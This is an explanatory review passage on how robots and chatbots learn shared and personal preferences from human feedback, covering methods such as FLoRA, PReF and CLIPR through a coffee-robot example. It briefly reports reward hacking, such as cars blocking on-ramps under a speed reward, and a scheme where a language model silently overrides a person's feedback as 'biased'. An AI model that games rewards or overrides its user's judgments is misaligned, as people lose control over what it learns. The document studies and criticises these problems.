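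*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) reports this effect in an experiment with 500 simulated people and a real robot arm. The rewards depended on the arm's distance from a bowl, its distance from a ball and its height above the table. Each simulated person gave one demonstration and then answered ten comparisons. DemPref learned well when it had all three features, but when one was missing, its behaviour got worse with more answers because it fitted every answer using only the two features it had.

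Their own method doesn't need a list of features. A neural network takes the robot's state as input and learns to score the person's demonstrations, corrections and preferred options higher than the alternatives, which include slightly altered versions of the same movement. It did better than DemPref when a feature was missing from the list, but worse when the list was complete. A list of features reduces the number of questions in the same way as ruling out twelve reward functions, and it fails in the same way if it is wrong. The network can still use only what the robot observes, so it cannot learn Ana's rule if its input doesn't show whether she is on a call.

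*Relative Behavioral Attributes* lets people give feedback in words instead of comparisons. A model first learns what a word such as "softer" or "faster" means from clips that someone has ranked by that attribute. The user then watches the agent and asks for a little more or less of the attribute. In tests on four tasks with nine attributes, about ten such requests were enough to get the desired behaviour, less than a tenth of what comparison-based methods needed. This should suit Ana if she wants the robot to move more quietly and the model has learned "quiet". But each new word needs its own ranked clips, so someone has to anticipate which words she will want to use.

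### Asking only when the model is unsure

The robot can also use people's behavior to look for a feature it is missing. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, by Andi Peng and colleagues, describes a robot that gets the instruction "throw away the can" and two demonstrations. The person steers it straight across a shirt on the floor in one demonstration and around a drill in the other. The instruction doesn't explain the difference, so something the person hasn't mentioned must matter.

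The system describes both scenes to GPT-4, prompts it for hidden preferences that could explain the change and the probability of each, and calculates the entropy of those probabilities. If the entropy is above 1, the robot asks the person to state the preference in words. For example, if GPT-4 assigns 90 per cent to "avoid electronics" and 10 per cent to one other explanation, the entropy is about 0.5 and the robot adopts "avoid electronics". With three explanations at 40, 30 and 30 per cent, the entropy is about 1.6, so the robot asks. GPT-4 then lists the objects that matter given the preference, and the robot learns from images with everything else masked out. A real four-legged robot trained this way walked around a laptop, although its demonstrations had included only a drill.

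Peng and colleagues first tested the system without questions, on nine simulated scenarios with preferences that most people share, such as keeping food away from a hot stove. It tended to do better than a version that used only the instruction, but the improvement was statistically significant in only four scenarios. They then had 12 people state their preferences for three tasks that depended on taste, such as picking up a favourite food. GPT-4's entropy was significantly higher on tasks like these, so it roughly indicated when the model was guessing. Robots that used the participants' answers succeeded more often than robots that relied on GPT-4's best guess. Participants also found stating a preference much less effort than editing a list of relevant objects.

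This is a sensible way to divide questions between a person and a model, but entropy measures only the model's uncertainty. If a language model is confident that people like a knock at the door, the robot will never ask Ana whether she does. The robot may also ask her whether the study door sticks, because the model is uncertain, when it could find out by trying the handle. The robot would do better to apply the working test first. If the question calls for guidance, the robot should look for the answer elsewhere, however uncertain the model is. If the question concerns a preference, the robot can use a confident guess as a default, but it should check with Ana when a mistake would bother her a lot.

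In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), the robot already has a reward for its task and asks only about side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way. It groups similar situations and asks more often in groups where earlier feedback differed from what it had predicted. It also chooses among feedback formats, including approval of an action, a correction, a choice between two actions and a demonstration. The choice depends on how much effort a format takes, how likely the person is to respond, and how well the robot's predictions matched the feedback after it last used that format.

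In four simulated domains, this caused no more harm than the alternatives, and often less. Corrections were the most effective format when used alone, but they require the person to watch the robot all the time. The experiments assumed that people answer immediately and never make a mistake, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain with someone like Ana. The division by subject is also only approximate. Almost everyone minds a broken vase, so the robot could have got that penalty from a language model and saved its questions for side effects that people disagree about.

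### The case for asking people for guidance

Asking people some questions about the task may be worth their time. A comparison gives at most one bit of information, while someone who points out which of eight objects matter can give up to eight bits in a few seconds. A person can also prevent damage by stopping a robot arm before it breaks something, rather than letting it learn from the accident.

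In EXPAND, the trainer rates an action and marks the parts of the image that matter. The algorithm turns each marked image into several training examples by making copies with everything outside the marks blurred. It trains the network to value actions the same way in the copies as in the original, which teaches the network to ignore the background. On the taxi puzzle and the four Atari games, EXPAND learned significantly better than methods that used only the ratings, and better than methods that used the marks in other ways.

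Marks could also help the robot learn preferences, though those experiments did not test this. If Ana rejects a clip and circles the phone in her hand, the robot learns that her objection has something to do with the phone. Without the circle, it might need many comparisons to work that out.

OHP-RL takes guidance from people who intervene while a real robot arm is learning. The arm gets a reward of 1 if it completes the task and 0 otherwise, and a person can take over at any moment with a three-dimensional mouse. Mo and colleagues treat each takeover as a comparison in which the person prefers her own action to the one the robot was about to take. Training then moves the robot's action towards hers and away from the rejected one, with a weight that depends on the situation:

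target weight = σ(Q(s, person's action) − Q(s, robot's current action))

σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. If the person's action is worth 0.8 and the robot's is worth 0.3, the target is σ(0.8 − 0.3) ≈ 0.62. Once the robot finds an action worth 0.9, the target drops to σ(0.8 − 0.9) ≈ 0.48. Where nobody has intervened, training pushes the weight towards 0.

Mo and colleagues compared the method with five others that also learn from interventions. The table shows how often the arm succeeded on its own after training.

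| Task | OHP-RL | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 100% | 100% |
| Pushing a ball | 70% | 46% |
| Moving a sandbag | 68% | 66% |

The advantage is large only for the ball, but OHP-RL also stood out on the sandbag when people just pulled the arm back to safety without showing it how to continue. Its success rate dropped to 52 per cent, while SILRI's, the next best, dropped to 30 per cent. Fairly rough help was therefore still useful. People also had to intervene less and less as training went on.

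OHP-RL still needed the task reward, without which it pressed the bell successfully only 34 per cent of the time. The interventions added a preference that the reward left out. The operators wanted the arm to come down on the bell from above, because a push from the side could tip it over. An arm trained without the interventions' preference signal often moved sideways close to the bell, while the one trained with it came down from above.

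Anyone who knew how easily the bell tips over would have given the same advice, so by the working test the operators were giving guidance. The weight suits guidance well because it shrinks once the robot has found an action at least as good, but it suits preferences less well. If Ana keeps steering the robot out of the study and the reward counts only delivered cups, then as the robot gets good at delivering coffee, its own action will score better than hers and her objection will count for less.

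The case for richer guidance is therefore strong, but the guidance does not have to come from Ana. An operator at the factory can stop the arm or mark the relevant objects just as well as she can, before the robot reaches her house. Tomas could do it too, as long as the robot does not also adopt his view of interruptions.

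## Keeping shared and personal rewards in separate parts of the model

Tomas can help train the robot without imposing his view of interruptions on Ana if the robot stores what they both want apart from what each wants alone. The simplest way to do this is to add a personal correction to a shared reward:

reward for a person = shared reward + that person's correction

For the coffee robot, the shared reward might contain the 10 for a delivery, the penalty of 20 for a spill and the penalty of 2 for the detour's delay. Ana's correction subtracts 5 when the robot enters the study during her call. Tomas likes his coffee hot, so his correction subtracts another 1.5 for the detour. Each route is then worth the following:

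| Route | Shared reward only | Ana, during a call | Tomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short way, dry floor | 9.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 |
| Short way, wet floor | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Detour | 8 | 8 | 6.5 |

The robot should take the detour for Ana and the short way for Tomas, whether or not the floor is wet. The robot uses the shared reward for a guest who has never answered a question, so it takes the short way when the floor is dry and the detour when it is wet.

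### Correcting a reward that someone has written

In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) start with a fixed reward that is available before training. This can be an engineer's rough formula, code written by GPT-5, or a reward function learned from demonstrations. A neural network then learns from comparisons what to add to that reward at each step.

Keeping the starting reward fixed helped a simulated robot arm learn to press a button. Cao and colleagues first trained a reward model on demonstrations. When they kept training the same model on comparisons, the arm's success rate levelled off at 20 per cent. When they instead froze the model and learned a separate correction, the success rate reached 100 per cent. A good starting reward also protected against wrong answers. With a tenth of the answers wrong, the arm succeeded 99 per cent of the time with the engineer's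 formula as the starting reward, and 16 per cent of the time without a starting reward.

Five volunteers then answered 400 comparisons to teach a robot arm to open a window. The arm learned faster and succeeded more often than with PEBBLE. However, the volunteers saw each clip's total reward as a rough reference, so their answers are weak evidence about what they personally wanted.

In another test, Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the starting reward. An agent trained on the reversed reward alone learned nothing useful, but with a correction it still reached 100 per cent. The correction had learned to undo the reversal, which means it contained most of the task. A correction therefore isn't necessarily personal. The simulated teacher here judged clips by the task's true reward, so the correction only fixed what the starting reward had got wrong.

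Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, try to keep the correction small. They sort the comparisons by whether the written reward already ranks the two runs as the person does, and minimise

misfit to the answers + λ₁ × (squared correction where they agree) + λ₂ × (squared correction to the preferred run where they disagree)

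Suppose the written reward scores the short way 9.4 and the detour 8, but Ana prefers the detour because she is on a call. The correction could fit her answer by raising the detour's score or lowering the short way's. The last term penalises raising the detour's score, so the correction mostly lowers the short way's. This suits written rewards that score some behaviour too highly, a flaw that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues believe covers most known cases of agents exploiting a flawed reward. Both λs shrink during training, so that enough answers can outweigh the assumption that the written reward errs in this way.

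They tested the method on tasks designed to provoke such exploitation. For example, a reward for high average speed leads cars to block a motorway's on-ramps. The method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. It also asks people to compare whole runs instead of short clips, which avoids most of the uncertainty about what they expect to happen after a clip ends.

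### A baseline objective with preferences beside it

Adding the shared and personal rewards fixes the weight of each. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning*, treat them as two objectives instead. They first train a policy on a baseline reward designed beforehand, then show people pairs of runs and train a reward model on their preferences. Because the baseline already rules out most bad behaviour, they can ask people only "when their input matters the most".

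The result is a set of Pareto-optimal policies, meaning that no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on the other. On a dry floor, both of the coffee robot's routes are Pareto-optimal for Ana. The short way scores 9.4 on the baseline and −5 on her preference, while the detour scores 8 and 0. If her preference has weight w and the baseline has weight 1 − w, the detour has the higher weighted total when w is above about 0.22.

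Marta and Holk's group collected comparisons in a user study and used them to train a policy for social navigation, in which a robot has to move among people. In the doctoral thesis *Towards safe, aligned, and efficient reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2025), Marta argues that this setup suits robots because most robot tasks come with a predefined goal, such as reaching a waypoint. *Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2024) develops a similar idea, with a robot that can adjust without retraining when its user's preferences change.

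Cao and colleagues object that somebody has to tune the weights by hand. This is a drawback, since Ana can't be expected to know that a weight of 0.22 keeps the robot out of her study. But a weight also makes the trade-off visible, and someone can change it later without asking for new comparisons.

### Learning one person's wishes without forgetting the task

Many robots will arrive with a working reward model, but personalising it by further training on the new user's answers can fail, as Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) show in *FLoRA*. Their simulated arm had a reward model for closing a drawer, and the new user wanted the arm to approach from the right. After ordinary training on 200 comparisons, the model gave high rewards only in a small region on the right. The arm learned to avoid the left side, but it might then push the table instead of the drawer. They call this catastrophic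 reward forgetting.

Each layer of a reward model multiplies its input x by a table of weights, W. FLoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two much narrower tables, B and A:

output = Wx + BAx

In a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W has 65,536 weights. B has 256 rows and 16 columns and A has 16 rows and 256 columns, so together they have 8,192. With so few weights to adjust, the model is less likely to overfit to a handful of answers. B starts at zero, so before training the adapted model gives the same rewards as the original.

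The table compares FLoRA with fine-tuning (ordinary further training) on six simulated tasks. "Style" is what the new user wants, such as keeping the arm on the right or the body high. Higher scores are better, but scores can't be compared across tasks.

| Task | Comparisons | Original task, FLoRA | Original task, fine-tuning | Style, FLoRA | Style, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a drawer | 400 | 4,622 | 3,412 | −3.9 | −10.7 |
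| Pressing a button | 400 | 1,825 | 1,290 | −4.4 | −7.4 |
| Pressing a button behind a wall | 400 | 1,645 | 727 | −13.4 | −4.9 |
| Walking, two legs | 100 | 686 | 333 | 917 | 864 |
| Running cheetah | 50 | 450 | 319 | −41 | −45 |
| Walking, four legs | 100 | 191 | 118 | 870 | 844 |

FLoRA kept more of the original task in all six cases. It still did so with fewer comparisons (20 to 200 per task), but fine-tuning then matched the new style better on three of the six. SURF often came close to FLoRA on both measures. The new user gave few answers compared with the number used to train the original reward models, which was 500 for the walking and running tasks, 5,000 for the drawer and 20,000 for the buttons.

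Marta and colleagues also tried the method on real robots. Spot, a four-legged robot, already knew how to follow a person, and they used 100 comparisons to train it to stay on a particular side. It reached the right place in 65 per cent of 20 trials with FLoRA, 75 per cent with SURF and 10 per cent with fine-tuning. But its built-in collision avoidance had to take over in 40 per cent of the trials with SURF and 10 per cent with FLoRA. In the other test, they trained a robot arm to close a drawer slowly. The arm moved most slowly and pushed the drawer furthest with FLoRA, but only by 2.6 centimetres. None of the methods closed the drawer.

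A simulated teacher gave the answers, even for the real robots. Unlike most simulated teachers, it judged clips by a separate style reward as well as the task's reward, so its answers also reflected a preference about something the task left open. These results are therefore better evidence about preferences than those from most of the robot experiments so far. But the preferences were simple. Several depended on a single coordinate, whereas Ana's rule depends on both the robot's position and her phone.

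Ana and Tomas could each have their own matrices B and A, and removing the matrices would restore the original reward exactly. But while Ana's are in use, they can change the reward in any state, including states she has never judged. The adapted reward for the drawer was 0.22 away from the original with FLoRA and 0.33 away with fine-tuning, using a distance measure that ignores potential-based shaping. FLoRA therefore reduces forgetting but does not eliminate it.

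### Chatbots with a personal reward model

Developers train chatbots from human feedback in much the same way, except that people compare replies to a prompt instead of clips. Developers usually train one reward model for all users. If one user prefers a formal reply and another prefers a casual one, that model gives both replies about the same score and satisfies neither user.

*Everyone Deserves a Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt at a remedy. It distinguishes general preferences, which reflect universal human values, from customised ones, which belong to a group of people or a situation. Cheng and colleagues trained a general reward model on fewer than 200,000 comparisons, then trained it further on customised ones. They found that the model could lose its general ability as it learned the customised preferences, a problem that FLoRA later addressed in robots.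 Using more varied general data helped, as did also training the model to imitate the customised replies.

ChatGPT produced the customised data by answering 13,000 questions as though it worked in academia, business, entertainment, or literature and art. Each field's own answer counted as the preferred one for that field, so the data doesn't reflect any individual's wishes. The "general" preferences, which include helpfulness and harmlessness, aren't guidance, because helpfulness mixes correct information with the kind of help that people happen to like.

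### Each user as a short list of weights

Training a reward model for every user takes too many answers. Reward factorization avoids this by learning a few reward components from many people and describing each user by how much weight each component gets:

reward for user u = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Suppose φ₁ scores brevity and φ₂ scores formality. A short, casual reply scores 2 and 0, and a long, formal one scores 0 and 3. If Ana's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the two replies are worth 1.6 and 0.6 to her, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 73 per cent chance that she picks the short one. If Tomas's weights are 0.3 and 0.7, the replies are worth 0.6 and 2.1 to him, and the chance that he picks the short one is 18 per cent.

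The idea comes from systems that use many people's partial ratings to work out what each of them would like. A full table of what 1,000 people think of 10,000 replies has ten million entries. With six components, each person has six weights and each reply has six scores, so 6,000 weights and 60,000 scores are enough to fill in the table. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models by training a neural network to calculate the component scores, so it can also score replies nobody has seen. For a new user, the network stays fixed and only the user's weights have to be learned.

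In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) measured how many answers this takes. Their method, PReF, asks a new user about the pair of replies for which the possible weights give the most conflicting predictions. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. After 5, 10 and 20 answers, a language model acting as the user preferred the personalised replies to the original ones 77, 83 and 85 per cent of the time. The figures were 78, 80 and 80 per cent for VPL, an earlier method that uses a neural network to summarise a user's answers, so PReF gained more from additional answers.

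The researchers also tested PReF with 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of replies. The first 15 answers determined the volunteer's weights. In the other 15 pairs, one reply came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it adapted to the volunteer. Volunteers chose the adapted version 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57 to 77), which is good evidence that a few answers can reveal something about a person's taste. The components themselves came from simulated users with traits the researchers had assigned, such as liking long replies.

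So few answers leave a lot of uncertainty about the weights. In PRISM, a large collection of people's opinions on chatbot replies, users have 5.7 conversations on average. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents each user by a range of possible tastes. Every answer gives an estimate μ with a variance σ², and more certain estimates count for more:

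combined estimate = (μ₁/σ₁² + μ₂/σ₂² + …) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …)

If one answer gives an estimate of 2 with variance 1 and another gives −1 with variance 4, the combined estimate is (2 − 0.25)/1.25 = 1.4. Components close to the user's combined estimate then get more weight.

The method also makes less confident predictions when the components disagree. Suppose two components have equal weight, and one scores the first reply higher by 3 while the other scores the second higher by 1. The first reply's average lead is 1, which would normally mean a 73 per cent chance of choosing it. The disagreement lowers this to about 65 per cent. Lee and colleagues report better predictions than earlier methods on three datasets, for both familiar and new users. A new user's weights come from a single pass through the network, with no further training.

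Borrowing from other people helps most when a user has said little, which is also when it is most likely to replace her taste with theirs. LoRe and the method from Lee and colleagues also require weights that are never negative and add up to 1. If one component rewards formality and none rewards casual replies, a user who dislikes formality can give that component a weight of 0 but can't make formality lower a reply's score. PReF allows negative weights.

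### Leaving correctness to a program

All the components so far come from people's answers. For some tasks, a program can do part of the judging. It can check a language model's final answer to a mathematics problem against the known solution, or run the model's code on a set of tests. People then need to judge only what the program can't, such as whether an explanation is clear or too long.

The simplest version adds the two scores, which can rank a faulty program above a correct one. Suppose a reply gets 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing, plus a style score between −1 and 1. A correct program with a style score of −0.5 gets a total of 0.5, while a faulty one with a style score of 0.9 gets 0.9. The language model could then learn to write attractive programs that don't work. A developer can prevent this by giving every failing reply a score of −1 or less and adding the style score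 only to replies that pass, which keeps every passing reply at 0 or above.

Checking correctness first also improves the questions Ana answers. If she compares only programs that have passed, her answers can't be about which one passes. They may still reflect false beliefs about things the tests don't cover, such as how fast each program runs. Similarly, a sensor in the robot's coffee cup could record whether the coffee arrived unspilled, and Ana would compare only successful deliveries.

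Scoring a program with tests separates guidance from preference more cleanly than factorization does, because the result doesn't depend on what most people like. But somebody still has to decide what the tests measure. If a test fails any program that takes longer than a second, the program's running time is a fact, but somebody chose the one-second limit. Similarly, a sensor can measure the coffee's temperature but not how hot Tomas likes it.

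### Shared does not mean factual

Without such a check, the shared part of a reward contains whatever people's answers have in common. Suppose the robot has learned perfectly that entering the study during a call is worth −5 to Ana and 0 to Tomas. All of the following splits predict the same answers:

| Shared reward | Ana's correction | Tomas's correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 |
| −2.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
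| −5 | 0 | +5 |

The answers alone don't determine how to split the reward into a shared part and personal corrections, so training needs another criterion. If it minimises the sum of the squared corrections, the shared reward becomes the average, −2.5, which neither Ana nor Tomas wants. With nine people like Tomas and one like Ana, the average is −0.5. If training instead minimises the sum of the corrections' absolute sizes, the shared reward for the same ten people becomes the median, 0. This puts Ana's rule entirely in her own correction, where it belongs, but only because she is in the minority. With nine people like Ana and one like Tomas, the median would be −5, and her rule would be part of the shared reward.

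Factorization has the same problem. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that many different sets of components and weights give identical predictions. If one component measured correctness and another measured brevity, a model could replace them with "correctness plus brevity" and "correctness minus brevity", adjust everybody's weights, and make the same predictions. GPT-4 gave the components that PReF had learned labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". These labels match the simulated users' traits well, but they all describe matters of taste, even though all users share the components.

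False beliefs can be shared too. If all ten people in a house wrongly think that the hall is wet, their answers will add a penalty for the hall to the shared reward. Shared forecasts can do similar harm, such as by adding a reward for waiting at the door. Pooling more answers makes these estimates more precise but no more factual.

Giving each person equal weight is fairer than giving each answer equal weight, but it doesn't solve this problem. Bose and colleagues average the misfit within each user before adding the users together, so someone who answers a thousand questions has no more weight than someone who answers ten, but nine users with the same taste still outweigh one with a different taste.

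To separate preference from guidance, the robot first needs data that identify who gave each answer and include several people's judgments of the same pairs, so that it can distinguish disagreement from carelessness. Overlapping answers show where people agree, but not why they agree. Such data are also rare. Shenfeld and colleagues had to add simulated answers to PRISM because its users hadn't judged the same replies.

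The working test suggests how to find out why. Suppose nine of the ten people in the house prefer the clip where the robot avoids the hall. Someone then tells them, truthfully, that the hall is dry, and asks again. If seven of them change their minds, their first answers probably rested on a belief about the floor, and the robot can rely on its own records about the hall. The other two may have a different reason, such as disliking the noise outside their rooms. For the door, the equivalent is to ask people about clips that both end with the coffee on the desk.

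This procedure can remove mistaken guidance from the shared reward, but it doesn't remove the majority's preferences. If nine people still want the robot to knock after learning everything relevant, knocking is a widely held preference and a reasonable default for a guest. For someone who disagrees, the personal part has to be large enough to outweigh that preference. In Cao and colleagues' model, the personal correction at each step is limited to between −1 and +1. If the shared reward gives 3 points for knocking, Ana's correction can only reduce them to 2, and the robot will keep knocking during her calls.

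## Whether a model can predict what a particular person wants

However a robot stores Ana's preferences, it has so far had to learn them by asking her. A language model's training text includes what millions of people have written about interruptions, noise and cold coffee, so it might be able to predict her answers without the robot having to ask. If it could do so reliably, separating preferences from guidance would matter much less in practice, because the robot could get both from the same automated source.

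A fair test compares the model's predictions with one person's answers and with a generic guess that uses no information about that person. If most people dislike interruptions, a model that always predicts dislike will probably be right about a given person without having learned anything about them.

### Judging how a robot looks to someone else

A model has to work out what Ana can see and hear to predict what will bother her. *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) tested late-2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo on questions about how a human observer would see a robot's behaviour. Verma's CV lists an earlier version of the study as *Preference Proxies*.

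In one of the 20 situations, a robot has to take a block to a place on its left or its right. It picks up the block and takes one step left. The model has to say whether an observer could now tell where the robot is going. Other questions ask whether the behaviour matches what the observer expects, whether the next steps are predictable, and whether the robot is hiding its goal. A hundred people answered the same questions, 20 for each of five settings, and their answers did not differ statistically significantly from GPT-4's.

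Verma and colleagues then added to the prompts that the observer could not see the robot. This made "can't say" the right answer, but GPT-4 gave it in only one of the 20 situations. They also gave the robot a label that was meant to be irrelevant, and GPT-4's scores fell. When they repeated the same question ten times, GPT-4 switched between yes and no. This result is weaker evidence because they had set the model's randomness to its maximum.

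People coped better with similar changes. Twenty new participants watched a video of a real robot stepping left, and 90 per cent recognised that its goal was clear. With an unreadable label on the robot, 85 per cent still did. When the researchers blurred the robot to hide what it was doing, 75 per cent chose "can't say". The test covered only one situation and used video instead of text, so the results are only loosely comparable with GPT-4's score of one in 20.

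GPT-4 seems to have matched the question to a familiar kind without inferring what the observer could see. Both models are three years old, so their scores are a poor guide to what models can do in 2026. The test is still useful because a robot passing behind Ana's chair may bother her only if she or her callers can hear it. But a perfect score would not show that a model can predict what she wants, since Tomas would hear the same wheels from the same chair and might not care.

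### Criticising behaviour that reaches the goal

A robot can complete its task and still do it badly, for instance by handing someone a pair of scissors with the points towards them. In *Task Success is not Enough*, Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether a vision-language model could catch such behaviour. They collected 175 videos of 51 household tasks, most showing a hand-held grabber that looks like a robot's gripper. From these they made 114 test cases, each with a faulty video, a good one, and a list of the faults people found.

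GPT-4V, as it was in January 2024, received up to 30 frames from each video and was asked to criticise what they showed. People standing in for a perfect vision system then told it which of the events it had criticised had never happened, and it could revise its answer.

| | GPT-4V alone | After corrections about what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Listed faults that it found | 69% | 63% |
| Criticisms that were valid | 62% | 98% |
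| Good videos in which it found no fault | 6% | 98% |
| Faulty videos in which it found some fault | 93% | 78% |

On its own, GPT-4V criticised nearly every video, good or bad. Its 262 criticisms of the faulty videos contained 116 errors about what had happened. It was much better at judging behaviour than at recognising what happened in a video. When Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4 a written description instead of the video, it identified and explained the fault in 110 of the 114 cases, although the person who wrote the description had already picked out much of what matters.

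Better cameras or newer models could correct these factual mistakes. GPT-4V applied what the researchers call common human preferences, such as not damaging a cabinet door. A robot can use these as defaults, but the study did not test whether the model could tell one person's wishes from another's.

When GPT-4V compared a good video with a faulty one, it picked the good one 96 per cent of the time. When both videos were good, or both faulty, it still ranked them, and justified the ranking by inventing a flaw in one of them. This suggests that such a model, given the coffee robot's two good routes, would pick one and give a reason for it, and its answer would not show that Ana and Tomas disagree.

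### When a "bias" may be a preference

A language model can also override a person's feedback. Nazir and Banerjee (2025), in *Zero-Shot LLMs in Human-in-the-Loop RL*, are concerned that "human biases and preferences can distort feedback". They use a small Mistral model either to replace human feedback altogether or to check each score a person gives and suggest a different one if it classifies the score as biased.

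They tested both on a simulated motorway with four lanes and 50 vehicles. No people took part, and the feedback came from three sets of rules. The "ideal" set gave normal feedback, while the "aggressive" and "conservative" sets gave what the paper calls biased feedback. The table shows some of the scores that the rules assign, and then how well the trained agents drove.

| | Ideal | Aggressive | Conservative |
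|---|---|---|---|
| Making no lane changes | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| Making three lane changes | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| Braking when a collision is 0.5 to 2 seconds away | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Accelerating in the same situation | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Having a clear road ahead | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Average time before the drive ended (maximum 40) | 40.0 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| Average total reward from the environment | 28.5 | 9.0 | 7.0 |

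Agents trained on the language model's feedback, or on aggressive feedback that the model had corrected, also scored 28.5. Nazir and Banerjee conclude that even minor biases in human feedback can do serious harm, and that a language model can prevent this harm.

But they also write that the aggressive and conservative rules are "designed to reflect different human preferences". If so, correcting them would mean replacing what a person wants with what the environment's designer wants. The working test is whether somebody else who knew the same facts would agree, and the result varies between rows of the table. Changing lanes is a matter of preference, because two people who know the same road may disagree about it if one likes to overtake and the other likes a quiet drive. Rewarding a driver for speeding up when a crash is a second away is a mistake on almost any view of what driving is for,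 and a cautious person would be especially unlikely to make it. The "conservative" rules share 14 of their 18 scores with the aggressive ones, so the crashes they caused are not evidence about cautious people.

The experiment could not have distinguished the two cases anyway, because it measured success by the environment's own reward, which favours speed and the right-hand lane. A separate measure of "misalignment" goes up with every lane change, so anyone who likes overtaking counts as misaligned. Strangely, the language model's feedback led to the same reward as the ideal rules, to three decimal places, in the standard scenario and in two harder ones. Perhaps all these agents learned to drive in the same way. The experiment included no agent trained without feedback, so it is unclear whether the language model's feedback helped.

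For someone like Ana, the most worrying part is how the model corrects scores. In Nazir and Banerjee's example, the model called a person's score of 0 biased and raised it to 0.3, partly because the environment's reward was positive and there had been no collision. Suppose the robot cuts through the study during a call, delivers the coffee without spilling any, and gets −5 from Ana. The delivery succeeded and sensors could detect no problem, so by the same reasoning her score is biased and should be higher. Her objection would disappear from the training data without her knowing. A safer system would flag the unusual score, tell Ana any fact she might be missing, and let her decide whether to change it.

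### Inferring wishes from a few examples

The systems so far had no information about the particular person. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024), in *PREDICT*, give GPT-4o up to five examples of how a user does a task, and have it write down what the user seems to like:

1. An agent does the same task using the current list of preferences, which is empty at first.
2. GPT-4o compares the result with the user's example and revises the list to explain the difference. The agent then tries again, up to three times.
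3. GPT-4o splits the list into separate preferences and scores how well each one fits the user's other examples, from −2 for a strong contradiction to +2 for strong confirmation. It drops any preference whose average is below 0.25.

Suppose Ana carries her own coffee on five mornings and walks around the study on the two when Tomas is on a call there. "Avoid the study" scores +2, +2, −2, −2 and −2, averaging −0.4, so the system drops it. "Avoid the study when someone is on a call" might score +2, +2, 0, 0 and 0, averaging 0.8, so the system keeps it. This works only if the record includes the calls. If the study floor was also wet on those two mornings, "avoid wet floors" would also pass the check.

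The same confusion arises in one of the experiments, where ten simulated users each moved around a small grid, collecting objects with a colour or shape they liked and avoiding ones they disliked. They also collected neutral objects that lay on the shortest path. GPT-4o's written description of the route did not identify which objects were merely on the way, so a user who picked up a triangle for that reason could appear to like triangles. PREDICT still scored 66 per cent higher than a method that copied the user's actions. On writing tasks, it scored 41 per cent higher than CIPHER, an earlier system that infers preferences from how people edit a draft. These percentages compare scores and do not measure how often PREDICT's guesses were right.

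*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025), by the same team, develops the method further and calls it PROSE. The system writes its own version of an email or summary, compares it with the user's, and revises its description of the user's style. It can also draw on up to three of the user's earlier texts. PROSE beat CIPHER by 33 per cent. Adding the user's earlier texts to the prompt alongside the description raised the lead to 47 per cent and did up to 9 per cent better than using the earlier texts alone. The user can also read and correct the description.

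GPT-4o played the users in both studies, and the preferences it was given largely determined how well a generic guess could do. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that an older benchmark included preferences such as "clear", which a language model's writing satisfies by default. They replaced these with preferences that the model would not satisfy unprompted, such as a summary in the style of an old radio broadcast. This makes it easier to see whether a system has learned anything, but it also guarantees that a generic guess does badly. Neither benchmark measures how often real people want something other than the default.

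### Asking a few questions and writing down rules

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with a generic guess, and used recent models. In its method, CLIPR, a language model is given examples of the choices it will have to make and identifies which of the user's preferences would affect them. It asks the user about those preferences and turns the answers into short rules such as "Always serve drinks cold". The user later accepts or rejects each choice it makes. If accuracy falls more than 1.5 standard deviations below its past average (below 68 per cent, for example, if the average is 80 per cent and the standard deviation is 8 points), the system can ask another question and propose a new rule. It adopts the new rule only if that rule does at least as well on the choices the user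 has already judged.

The table shows how often a model picked the option the user wanted, averaged over Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.2. GATE also asks questions, but keeps the whole conversation instead of writing rules.

| Task | No information about the user | GATE | CIPHER | CLIPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in a kitchen | 50% | 64% | 73% | 83% |
| Putting household objects away | 28% | 34% | 44% | 48% |
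| Fetching drinks, fruit and other objects | 31% | 60% | 58% | 67% |

Several options satisfied each request, but the user wanted only one. Even with models from late 2025, a generic guess was right half the time in the kitchen and less than a third of the time elsewhere. Using the user's answers to up to ten questions, together with their corrections, raised this rate by 20 to 36 percentage points. The corrections are also personal data, so someone who answers ten questions and then corrects thirty choices has given the system much more than ten pieces of information.

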